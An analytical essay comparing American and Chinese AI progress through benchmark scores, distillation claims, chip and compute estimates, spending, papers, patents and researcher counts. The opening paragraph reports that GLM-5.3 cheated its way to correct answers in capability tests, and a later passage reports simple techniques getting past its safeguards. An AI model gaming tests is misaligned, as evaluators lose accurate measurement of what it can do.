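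But shortcuts do turn up in capability tests. In October 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) described the security firm Irregular's tests of Z.ai's newest model. A tester who counted only correct answers would have overrated the model. GLM-5.3 still completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, though it trailed the leading models.

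### Models missing from the comparison

CAISI's July results included Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected cyber defenders. On ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, CAISI scored the Chinese model GLM-5.2 at 21 percent, GPT-5.5 at 41 percent and Mythos Preview at 57 percent. The American lead is therefore about 20 points without the restricted model and about 36 with it.

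Neither figure compares the two countries' best models. An American agency can get access to a restricted American model but is unlikely to get the same access to a Chinese one. Chinese laboratories may also have stronger models that they haven't released. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Z.ai would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened safety controls. American delays can be longer. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it.

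### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in summer 2026

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 with results on 35 benchmarks it had chosen itself. By scaling01's count, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability, which they found to be significantly below that of the most recent American models. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole exercise in one attempt out of ten, while the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven.

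None of Moonshot's 35 benchmarks tested hacking, so its results don't contradict the joint assessment. scaling01 points out that 24 of them tested vision or agentic tasks, and that the list had no serious mathematics. In early results from Epoch AI's own advanced mathematics benchmark, Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on more than half of the benchmarks, but Moonshot conceded, in a passage Clark quotes in *Import AI 465*, that the model's overall performance "still trails" Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Clark, a co-founder of Moonshot's competitor Anthropic, suspects that Moonshot tuned the model around the tests in a way that weakened its performance elsewhere. Clark offers this as an impression, without a measurement.

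Z.ai's comparison of GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding was bolder and held up less well. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent on SWE-Bench Verified, against 87 for Opus 4.8, and 42 percent on PortBench, against 61. But outside tests sometimes support a developer's claims. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that FrontierSWE, an independent benchmark of difficult software projects, ranked GLM-5.2 fifth and its successor second, behind Fable 5.

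Developers sometimes also leave out tests their models do relatively well on. Z.ai published no hacking results for GLM-5.2, yet hacking was one of its relative strengths. CAISI found that it matched a four-month-old American model in hacking, but only a six-month-old one overall.

Small differences between such scores mean little. GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent on ExploitBench in CAISI's report of 8 July and 24 percent in the joint assessment two weeks later. That sort of variation could explain a lead of 2 or 3 points, but not Kimi K3's lead of 8 points.

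### Do the tests underrate open-weight models?

Anyone can adapt an open-weight model to a particular job, so a determined user may get more out of it than a tester who runs it unmodified. UK AISI says its set-up "likely slightly underestimates" the maximum ability of open-weight models because it didn't look for adjustments that might have improved their performance. "Slightly" is UK AISI's own judgement, and it gives no figure.

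Price is another reason to suspect that the tests underrate these models. UK AISI gave every model the same number of tokens in its simulated network attack. At advertised prices, a full run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For $85, someone could run DeepSeek V4 Pro about 70 times. The extra runs would help if its failures were partly bad luck, but not if every run got stuck at the same step.

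scaling01 argues that the tests err in the other direction and understate the American lead. Standard benchmarks don't draw the best possible performance out of American models either, and they ignore how fast and efficiently a model reaches its answers. Both arguments are plausible, and they concern different things. A security agency worried about attackers with little money and plenty of time should give more weight to the first. Someone asking which country could put more AI to work in a crisis should give more weight to scaling01's.

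### The American government's stake

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so a sceptic may suspect that it makes Chinese models look weak. Other researchers can partly test this suspicion by downloading the Chinese models and repeating the public tests. They can't inspect or repeat PortBench, because CAISI keeps the tasks secret, which protects the benchmark from contamination.

Results from outside CAISI offer some reassurance about its findings. ARC-AGI-2, the other test on which DeepSeek V4 Pro did badly, belongs to a private foundation. Epoch AI's scores for DeepSeek V4 Pro imply a lag of six and a half to ten and a half months, depending on the rule for deciding when a model has caught up, and CAISI's estimate of eight months falls inside that range. Epoch AI's average lag for open-weight models in early 2026 is shorter, at four months, but it covers several models and uses a generous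 rule.

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for Epoch, puts even the newer GLM-5.3 further behind on hacking than CAISI put GLM-5.2. The nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Epoch and SaferAI have their own interests, but they don't answer to the Commerce Department, and they also find Chinese models some months behind.

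It is also unclear which result would suit Washington. Officials who want to sell American AI abroad would like Chinese models to look weak, while those who want to restrict Chinese models would like them to look dangerous. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that in September CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet. They work at Anthropic, which also has something to gain from the alarm. In their own tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time and never got past those of the protected Claude models. A tester's stake in the result is a reason to look for a second measurement, but you can't tell from the stake alone which way to correct the first.

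### Learning from a rival's outputs

Even if Chinese models got perfect scores, people would still dispute what their developers had achieved, because American officials accuse those developers of distilling American models. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory on the subject. According to The Next Web, the agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation.

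Two US House committees, the Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, went further in November, concluding that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models. They cited federal investigations that found major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect those models' outputs. Their inquiry drew on company documents and on classified briefings, which outsiders can't check.

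Ability learned this way counts as progress when judging what a Chinese model can do. The same committees warn that GLM-5.3 gives anyone powerful hacking abilities, and those abilities are equally dangerous however the model acquired them. But their origin matters a great deal when judging what a Chinese laboratory could have built alone, and in that case "apparent" may be the right word for the progress.

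A distilled model might also be weaker than its scores suggest. A White House memo of April 2026 argued that such models match the originals only on selected benchmarks. *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* gives a counterexample. GLM-5.1, which Z.ai allegedly distilled from Claude Opus 4.6, beat Opus 4.6 on an unpublished test of ten hacking scenarios. The security researchers who built the test had found the flaws used in it themselves, so the model is unlikely to have memorised them. One small test can't show how often this happens, but it shows that a model can outperform its alleged teacher on tasks its developer couldn't have prepared for.

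Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). That description is fair, since American companies appear to distill their own models. For example, scaling01 thinks Fable 5 is probably a smaller model distilled from Mythos. The American objection is to distillation without permission, since OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to build competing models. But whether a developer broke the rules is a separate question from how much it gained by doing so, and only the second matters for judging Chinese ability.

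An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason for the narrowing gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. scaling01 also treats it as one of several possible explanations. Developers that are behind can see which approaches have worked for the leaders, and developers can train for the abilities that popular benchmarks measure. Observers also tend to focus on the Chinese laboratories that are improving fastest, which makes the whole industry's progress look faster than it is. Nobody outside the companies knows how much each factor contributes.

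The time lag doesn't show whether a Chinese laboratory relies on distillation. A laboratory that depended entirely on it would trail by some months, because it would have to wait for each American release, collect outputs and train its own model, but an independent laboratory with fewer chips would probably trail by some months too. Better evidence of independence would be an ability that appeared in a Chinese model when its developer had no access to an American model with that ability.

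GLM-5.3 is close to such a case. Z.ai announced it about four months after Mythos Preview, and Fasano and colleagues say both models are strong at exploiting software flaws without human help. Z.ai probably had no access to Mythos Preview, because Anthropic had restricted it to trusted defenders. But Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, two months before Z.ai's announcement, so Z.ai could have learned from that model instead.

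If American companies managed to cut off access, existing Chinese models would keep their abilities, which are already in their weights. The loss would affect later models, especially those from developers that had relied most on distillation. Ahmed's forecast of a lag of up to nine months assumes some such effect from the crackdown on distillation, but it also factors in export controls and the state of China's own chips. If the gap widens in 2027, test scores alone won't show which of these was responsible.

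## Chips, computing power and money

Test scores only describe released models. To judge what Chinese laboratories could build next, or how they would manage without distillation, outsiders estimate the laboratories' chips, computing power and money. A purchase of 50,000 chips is harder to hide than a model, because suppliers report sales to shareholders, customs offices record shipments, and data centres need land and electricity.

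Training a model takes a certain number of arithmetic operations, and the number a developer can carry out is

operations = number of chips × peak speed of each × share of that speed achieved × time

A laboratory with half as many chips can still train the same model, but it needs twice as long and can test half as many ideas in a year. It also needs chips to answer its customers' questions.

Compute sets limits of this kind, but it doesn't determine how good the models are. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips in less than two months. By one count, Chinese developers now have access to more than a thousand times as much compute, so the national total is a poor guide to what one well-run laboratory can do. Many weak chips also don't simply add up to a few strong ones. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* quotes Jensen Huang, the head of the American chip company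 Nvidia, asking why China can't just use four or ten times as many chips. Huang has a commercial interest in the question, since he would like to sell more chips to China. Software is part of the answer. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on chips from Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

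Analysts add up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022. They usually divide a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, counts as about half an H100. The unit is a better measure of capacity for training models than for answering users. Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export controls, counts as only 0.15 of an H100. But its memory is fast, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls it arguably more powerful than an H100 for answering users. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which come to only 224,000 H100-equivalents. Estimates of how many customers Chinese companies can serve would be far too low if they relied on that total.

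### Finding supercomputers one at a time

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), a study with Epoch AI, lists about 500 systems worldwide that began operating between 2019 and 2025. The team ran automated Google searches, and two Chinese-language analysts looked for systems in China and Hong Kong. The team keeps the Chinese search method secret because Chinese web pages were removed or replaced with malware after earlier public reports cited them.

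The Chinese announcements were hard to use. Many left out the type or number of chips. Some gave a computing speed without the numerical precision, the number of bits a chip uses to store each number. An H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so an estimate based on a speed without a precision can easily be off by a factor of two. Some sources gave one total for a computing zone with several separate data centres, and others counted server racks, which analysts couldn't easily convert into a number of chips. The researchers met the same problems in other countries, but less often than in China.

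The missing precision also matters for national totals. A reader's comment under ChinaTalk's estimate cites a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second.) That equals 1.6 million H100s if the operations are 16-bit, or 800,000 if they are 8-bit. The larger figure looks more likely. The market research firm IDC put China's 16-bit total at 725,000 petaflops in 2024, after growth of at least 60 percent in every year since 2020. The smaller figure would mean that growth had dropped to about 10 percent.

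Pilz and colleagues estimate that their list covers 10–20% of Chinese capacity, about the same share as for the United States. This is some reassurance that Chinese secrecy hasn't made China look far smaller relative to the United States than it is. The American systems on the list add up to 850,000 H100-equivalents and the Chinese ones to 110,000, a ratio of nearly 8 to 1. But because the coverage range is wide, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 4 to 1, if the list covers 20% of American capacity and 10% of Chinese, to about 15 to 1, if those percentages are reversed.

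The researchers also measured coverage differently for China than for other countries. They compared their Chinese total with IDC's, but they found no reliable total for any other country, so they relied on estimates of chip production and of the chips that large companies own. If IDC missed smuggled chips, the list covers less of China than it seems to. Coverage also varies widely by company. The list accounts for 43 percent of Meta's chips, 3 percent of those owned by ByteDance (the Chinese company behind TikTok) and none of Tencent's, although these figures leave out Chinese systems whose chip type is unknown. The list is therefore better evidence about national shares than about which Chinese companies have the most compute.

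### Counting Huawei's chips by their memory

Huawei doesn't publish how many chips it makes, so analysts estimate its output from the parts it needs. The scarcest is high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, and its median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million. Those 1.5 million chips would have about as much computing power as 880,000 Nvidia H100s. That is less than 4 percent of the computing power Nvidia will produce, and at most 6 percent within Epoch's uncertainty range.

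Such estimates are sensitive to their assumptions. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million memory stacks before American controls on them took effect, and Epoch assumes that Huawei received 80 percent, or 10.4 million. Huawei's production up to the end of 2025 would have used about 7.6 million of these. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for 280,000 Ascend 910C chips, at eight stacks each and with a fifth lost in packaging. If Huawei received 70 percent instead, only 1.5 million would remain, enough for 150,000 chips.

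Epoch's full estimate for 2026 has four parts:

| Source of memory | Ascend chips |
|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese-made | 750,000 |
| Old stockpile and memory smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Memory smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

The assumption about memory supply affects the total most. For Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Epoch starts from forecasts of factory capacity. It assumes that factories reach the forecast levels only at the end of each year and that a wafer takes five months to become a finished chip. Both choices are sensible, but together they reduce the result from close to a million to 240,000.

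Epoch notes that its median matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million chips. The match is weaker support than it looks, because half of Epoch's total, the 750,000 chips with slower memory, comes from another press report about Huawei's plans. The memory forecasts come from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which also predicted in September 2025 that the Chinese factories making Huawei's processors would stop being the bottleneck by the end of that year. If that prediction was too optimistic, a count based on memory gives only an upper limit on output.

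### Counting smuggled chips

The United States has banned sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have supplied some. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses two approaches to estimate that they had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

On the export side, Epoch collected indictments and press investigations, which allege that about 282,000 H100-equivalents were diverted. Two cases make up almost 90 percent of this total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. In the other, journalists found that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had imported. Epoch reduced the total to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached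 China, then increased it to account for undetected smuggling.

The estimate depends most on the detection rate. If 200,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really reached China and investigators detect 80 percent of smuggling, the true total is 250,000. If they detect 10 percent, it is 2 million. Epoch considers any detection rate in that range possible and uses 25 percent as its middle value. It bases that figure partly on research into how often tax evasion and corporate fraud are detected, which is a reasonable analogy but not evidence about chip smuggling.

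On the Chinese side, Epoch multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each might sell in a year, following a method from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. CNAS (2025) had found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can advertise chips they don't have, and more than one seller can advertise the same chips.

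ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS estimate for 2024 and Epoch used the CNAS method, so ChinaTalk's figure doesn't independently confirm Epoch's. The estimates can also change suddenly. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when the Supermicro case became public.

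Official records provide firmer evidence of much smaller amounts. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, found in Chinese government records that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. It also traced 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million. These records show that smuggling happens and identify some of the buyers, but they do not show its full scale, which C4ADS says they almost certainly understate.

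Customs data might reveal more about the scale of smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Customs records can differ for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country. Some of these servers may also already be in Epoch's list of cases, so this estimate can't be added to the total from that list.

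### Multiplying uncertain numbers

ChinaTalk combined smuggled chips with every other source it could count. The figures are in H100-equivalents.

| Source | Middle estimate | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
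| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Computing power rented abroad is the largest item and the one observers know least about. Chinese companies can legally rent many chips in foreign data centres that they couldn't legally import, and the large American cloud companies wouldn't tell ChinaTalk how much of their capacity serves Chinese customers.

A second ChinaTalk analyst, Nick Corvino, worked independently from estimates of demand and also got 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Corvino estimated that Chinese AI services need 237,000 H100-equivalents running at any moment. If the chips installed for this work are busy 55 percent of the time, China needs 431,000 of them. Another 128,000 for training brings the total to about 558,000. Corvino assumed that 20 percent of all the chips China has acquired are in use at any moment, so he divided 558,000 by 0.2.

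The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Corvino considers anything from 10 to 30 percent plausible for that last step, which gives totals from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million. The method also appears to count some idle time twice, since the 558,000 already includes chips that are idle between requests or training runs. Dividing only the busy chips by 0.2 would give about 1.4 million. Corvino acknowledges that both analysts could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

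Utilisation may be low. ChinaTalk has described Chinese press reports of a surplus of computing power after many companies stopped training new models, and of "fake" clusters of 10,000 chips. By 2026, however, Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* reported that shortages of compute were holding Chinese AI back. A surplus and a shortage can exist at once if the idle chips are too weak, too scattered or not held by the companies that need them.

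The example below uses smuggled chips to show how quickly the uncertainty grows. It starts with Epoch's range for the number of chips. The average smuggled chip has the computing power of about 1.2 H100s in ChinaTalk's figures and 1.42 in Epoch's, because Epoch assumes that more of the chips are recent models. For utilisation, the example uses Corvino's 10 to 30 percent, although scarce smuggled chips may well be used more than average.

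| Step | Low | Middle | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips | 211,000 | 466,000 | 1,086,000 | 5 |
| × H100s per chip (1.2, 1.3, 1.42) | 253,000 | 606,000 | 1,542,000 | 6 |
| × share in use (10%, 20%, 30%) | 25,000 | 121,000 | 463,000 | 18 |

The analysts disagree little about performance, so that step barely widens the range, but utilisation triples it. A factor of 18 overstates the uncertainty, since all three numbers are unlikely to be at their lowest or highest together. Analysts therefore run simulations that draw random values for each input thousands of times and record the spread of the results. The range would shrink to a factor of about seven if the three errors were unrelated, but would be wider than that if they had a common cause. Epoch allowed for a common cause in its smuggling model by making sellers' volumes rise and fall partly together.

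### The $5.6 million model

In December 2024 DeepSeek (2024) reported that the full training of V3 had taken 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for China. It assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, which put the cost at $5.576 million. DeepSeek didn't pay this amount in rent, because it trained the model on what it calls its own cluster.

The same paragraph of DeepSeek's report states that the sum leaves out earlier research and trial runs. The sum also excludes salaries and the cost of serving users. Pilz and colleagues assume a price of $25,000 per H800. At that price, the 2,048 chips would have cost about $51 million, or nearly $90 million with servers and networking. DeepSeek also used one of its R1 reasoning models to improve V3's reasoning, in a stage for which it lists only $10,000. That amount can hardly include the cost of developing the R1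 model.

DeepSeek's reported chip-hours are believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas for training costs to predict about 2.5 million hours for a model of V3's size and training data. It put the cost at $2.9 million because it assumed a lower price for computing, and the choice of price alone can almost halve the headline figure. Corvino multiplied DeepSeek's hours by 1.5 in the demand estimate, reasoning that Chinese laboratories have motives to understate their use of chips. The suspicion is fair, but the formulas give little evidence that DeepSeek did so in this case.

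The figure became famous in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, which it had built on V3. On 27 January Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value as investors wondered whether AI companies would still need so many chips. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) repeated a claim that V3 had cost one-fiftieth as much as comparable models. The ratio means little unless the other models' costs also cover only a final training run at an assumed rental price. Many readers confused the cost of one successful training run with that of building a laboratory that could produce it. Cheaper training doesn't necessarily mean a company will need fewer chips, since DeepSeek wrote that its savings would let it train larger models.

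In September 2025, DeepSeek published a cost of $294,000 for R1 in the journal *Nature*, but this covers only turning V3 into R1. The combined figure for both models is about $5.9 million, which still excludes research and failed attempts.

### Money announced, raised and spent

Claims about Chinese spending often treat announced money as money already spent. Colvin, Babou and colleagues (2019) noted in *A Tentative Framework for Examining U.S. and Chinese Expenditures* that Chinese governments had announced large sums for AI, but that it was unclear how much they were spending, who was providing the money and who was receiving it.

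In government guidance funds, for example, a central or local government puts in some capital and invites companies and private investors to add much more. In *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Acharya and Arnold (2019) identified 48 funds that might invest in AI, with announced targets totaling $628 billion. Chinese guidance funds had generally raised no more than a third of their targets, so these 48 probably had at most $209 billion. If they invested a fifth of that each year, which is fast for such funds, they spent about $40 billion in 2018. Most of them also invested in other technologies, and Acharya and Arnold put the AI share at $2–8 billion, on assumptions they call very generous. That is around 1 percent of the announced sum, and little of it would have paid for research.

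Their study mainly aimed to test a much-quoted figure. In July 2018 an American general, VeraLinn Jamieson, estimated that total spending on AI systems in China would reach at least $70 billion by 2020. Jamieson didn't say that this was government money or that it was for research, and the method isn't public. Commentators still compared the $70 billion with the roughly $4 billion that the Pentagon planned to spend on AI research.

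Acharya and Arnold started with the finance ministry's accounts for 2018 and estimated how much of each research category went to AI. For basic research, they looked at grants from the National Natural Science Foundation and found a share of 1 to 3 percent. For applied research and development, they read government calls for proposals covering 594 projects, of which 22 concerned AI by a strict definition and 85 by a generous one. After adjusting for the size of each programme, they estimated a share of 3 to 10 percent. The ministry doesn't publish military research spending, so they assumed that spending missing from the itemised accounts might be military, that about 60 percent of it was research, and that 1 to 10 percent of this research concerned AI.

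The total came to between $2.0 billion and $8.4 billion. Acharya and Arnold ask readers to rely only on the order of magnitude, which was enough to reject estimates in the tens of billions. The ministry's accounts alone gave reason to doubt the $70 billion figure, because they show $63.3 billion of itemised government research spending across all fields. The study used Chinese budget documents and grant records that anyone quoting the general could have checked. It is too old to show what China spends now, but the method still works.

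Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* judged in 2025 that China probably had more government-led funding for AI than the United States, but that the United States had far more private investment. The 23-to-1 American lead in the AI Index's figures for 2025 is in private investment, where the American advantage is greatest.

Private investment here means money that outside investors put into AI companies. It excludes most government funding and what large companies spend from their own revenue. Excluding company spending is an especially serious omission in China, where firms such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance do much of the AI work. According to Epoch AI, Chinese buyers imported almost $18 billion worth of H20 chips in little over a year, between the chip's launch in 2024 and the American restrictions of April 2025. That is more than the $12.4 billion that investors put into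 Chinese AI companies in all of 2025.

A dollar also buys less compute for Chinese companies that depend on smuggled chips, which can cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Even so, the gap in compute appears smaller than the gap in private investment. By ChinaTalk's figures, China has access to 2.8 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, so all other countries together have about six times as much. If chips rented abroad don't count as China's, the ratio is about 10 to 1, still less than half the 23 to 1 ratio in private investment.

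## Counts of papers, patents, people and users

Unlike chips and money, which are inputs to AI research, papers and patents are among its results. They are easy to count because publishers and patent offices keep databases, but the totals vary widely between databases.

### Papers

For *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China* (2019), Ish, Lohn and Curriden searched two databases for "machine learning". Scopus, an international database, returned 4,365 articles from institutions in China. CNKI, the Chinese journal database, returned 10,733 results for the equivalent Chinese term.

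An English-only count therefore misses a large part of Chinese research. The two counts add up to 15,098, but the true total may differ because researchers may publish the same work in both languages, and the databases may search different parts of a paper or include different kinds of document. Ish and colleagues collected no data on citations, so their counts don't indicate quality. They concluded only that the English and Chinese literatures were of roughly similar size.

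Even the year in which China overtook the United States depends on the method. Ish and colleagues put it at 2008, using Scopus and a list of AI keywords. One keyword was "logistic regression", a statistical method common in many other fields, so their count probably includes papers that have little to do with AI. Min, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?*, used DBLP, a computer science bibliography, and put the year at 2014 for papers written entirely within one country and 2015 when they included international collaborations.

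The AI Index also counts only English-language publications. Stanford HAI credits China with 17.8 percent of the world's AI publications in 2024 and the United States with 7.3 percent, but it couldn't assign a country to 39.3 percent of them. Leaving those out would raise China's share to 29 percent and the American share to 12 percent.

The Next Web's article on the same edition gives China 23.2 percent of publications and 69.7 percent of patents, while Stanford's chapter gives it 74.2 percent of patents. The article's patent figure matches the previous edition's figure for 2023, so both of its figures may come from that edition. If so, China's share of publications appears to have fallen by more than 5 points in a year. But the share of publications with no known country jumped in 2024, probably because of changes in the database's records, and that could explain the fall.

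Counting papers also gives a different result from measuring their quality. Min and colleagues scored each country by how many of its papers were among the most-cited 20 percent. A country would score 1 if 20 percent of its papers were in that group, and 0.5 if only 10 percent were. Between 2000 and 2019 China's score rose from about 0.5 to nearly 1, while the American score was almost always above 1.5. China also trailed in its share of papers at leading conferences.

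A country can have a lower average and still produce more excellent papers. In another database's figures for 2017–2021, 4.9 percent of American AI papers without Chinese co-authors were among the most-cited 1 percent, compared with 3.3 percent of Chinese papers without American co-authors. China published so many more papers that it still had slightly more in this top group, about 3,500 to 3,300. Joint papers had the highest share, at 6.1 percent, and a count by country has to split them or count them twice.

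Citations are an imperfect measure of quality too. At least half the citations of Chinese AI papers came from within China, while most citations of American papers came from abroad. Min and colleagues suggest that this may reflect who reads the papers rather than how good they are. According to more recent figures from Stanford HAI, the US lead among the most-cited publications has nearly closed. Of the 100 most-cited AI publications of 2024, 46 had authors in the United States and 41 in China, compared with 64 and 33 in 2021.

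### Measuring imitation

Min and colleagues also tested whether Chinese researchers followed American ones in their choice of topics. They compared the keywords of papers whose authors were all in China with those of papers whose authors were all in the United States, using a measure called Jaccard similarity:

similarity = number of keywords on both lists / number of different keywords on the two lists together

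If two lists of 100 keywords have 50 in common, they contain 150 different keywords, so their similarity is 50 out of 150, or one third. For each year of American papers, the researchers found the year of Chinese papers with the most similar keywords. The American keywords of 2007 were most similar to the Chinese keywords of 2016, a lag of nine years. The lag averaged 5.6 years for 2000–2009, then fell to five years in 2010, one year in 2015 and zero in 2018.

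The lag of zero for 2018 is weaker evidence than it looks. The data end in 2019, so the researchers could compare American papers from 2018 only with Chinese papers from the same year or the next, and could not have found a lag longer than one year. The earlier fall in the lag is more convincing, because they found a lag of one year for 2015, when they could have found up to four. Ish and colleagues, using different data and another measure of similarity, also found that Chinese topics trailed American ones until about 2010 and then converged with them.

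Similar keywords don't prove imitation, however. If researchers in both countries took up deep learning after the same breakthrough, their keywords would converge without either group copying the other. Keywords also show only what a paper is about, and a country can work on the newest topics without contributing much to them.

### Patents

China's lead is largest in patents. Patent offices granted about 131,000 AI patents worldwide in 2024, and Stanford HAI attributes 74.2 percent of them to China and 12.1 percent to the United States. But later patents cite American AI patents more than Chinese ones. Of all citations of AI patents granted between 2010 and 2024, American patents received 51.9 percent and Chinese patents 29.8 percent.

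American patents lead in citations partly because they are older and have had longer to collect them. The United States had 42.8 percent of patent grants in 2015. Inventors also tend to cite patents from their own country, and American applicants have a legal duty to disclose relevant earlier inventions, which lengthens their citation lists. American filings often cite Chinese patents, far more than Chinese filings cite American ones, so low citation totals don't show that Chinese patents are worthless.

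A patent protects an invention only where an office has granted it. An inventor who pays for protection in several countries presumably expects the invention to be worth something there. But most Chinese AI patents covered only China, according to a 2019 study that Min and colleagues cite. Chinese local governments also subsidised patents for many years, which rewarded people for patenting ideas of little value. The national patent office told local governments to end the subsidies by 2025. Counting only inventions with patents in at least two countries would remove many of the weakest inventions, but also good ones whose owners care only about the Chinese market.

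### People

Anyone counting AI researchers by country has to decide who counts as Chinese. Someone who grew up in Wuhan, took a doctorate at Stanford and works for Google in California is Chinese by nationality and American by workplace, and may have trained in both countries. A count by workplace is better evidence of what each country's laboratories can do now, while one by first degree is better evidence of what Chinese universities produce and how many people might one day return.

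Some counts leave China out. Stanford HAI lists 220,520 top AI authors and inventors in the United States in 2025, more than four times as many as in second-placed India. China isn't on the list because Zeki, the company that supplied the data, covers only people outside China. Readers therefore can't use the ranking to tell whether the United States has more AI researchers than China.

Definitions of an AI expert also vary. Ding's 2018 report gave figures of 39,200 in China and 78,700 in the United States, taken from a Tencent study that focused on employees of AI companies. Other researchers counted profiles on LinkedIn, which few people in China use, or people who had published conference papers, which leaves out most of the engineers who apply existing models.

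*National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (Ding, 2023), written for a US Senate committee, counts universities that employed at least one researcher with a paper at a leading AI conference. In 2020–2021, there were 159 in the United States and 29 in China. This count is evidence of how widely a country can offer good training in AI, but poor evidence of how many researchers it has, because a university with one such researcher counts as much as a university with a hundred.

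### Two composite indices

A composite index combines several indicators into one score, and its designer must decide how much each one counts. Ding weighted four drivers of AI development equally in the 2018 AI Potential Index and estimated each country's percentage of the world total.

| Driver | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research and algorithms | 16.8 | 37.3 |
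| Commercial AI sector | 25.9 | 41.1 |
| Index (average) | 17 | 33 |

China scored about half as high as the United States on the index and led only in data, which Ding measured by the number of mobile phone users because comparable figures for data itself weren't available. An executive at Baidu had argued that data would matter most. Ding calculated that data would have to count more than four times as much as each of the other drivers for China to match the United States. The scores in the table give a figure of about 5.2, which would make data 64 percent of the index instead of 25 percent.

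So the American lead didn't depend on equal weights, but its size depended on the choice of indicators. The commercial score averages three indicators, including China's share of investment in AI companies in 2012–2016 (6.6 percent) and its share of start-up funding in 2017 (48 percent). If Ding had used only the 2017 funding figures, China's index would have been 23 and the American index 32, putting China at about 70 percent of the American level instead of half.

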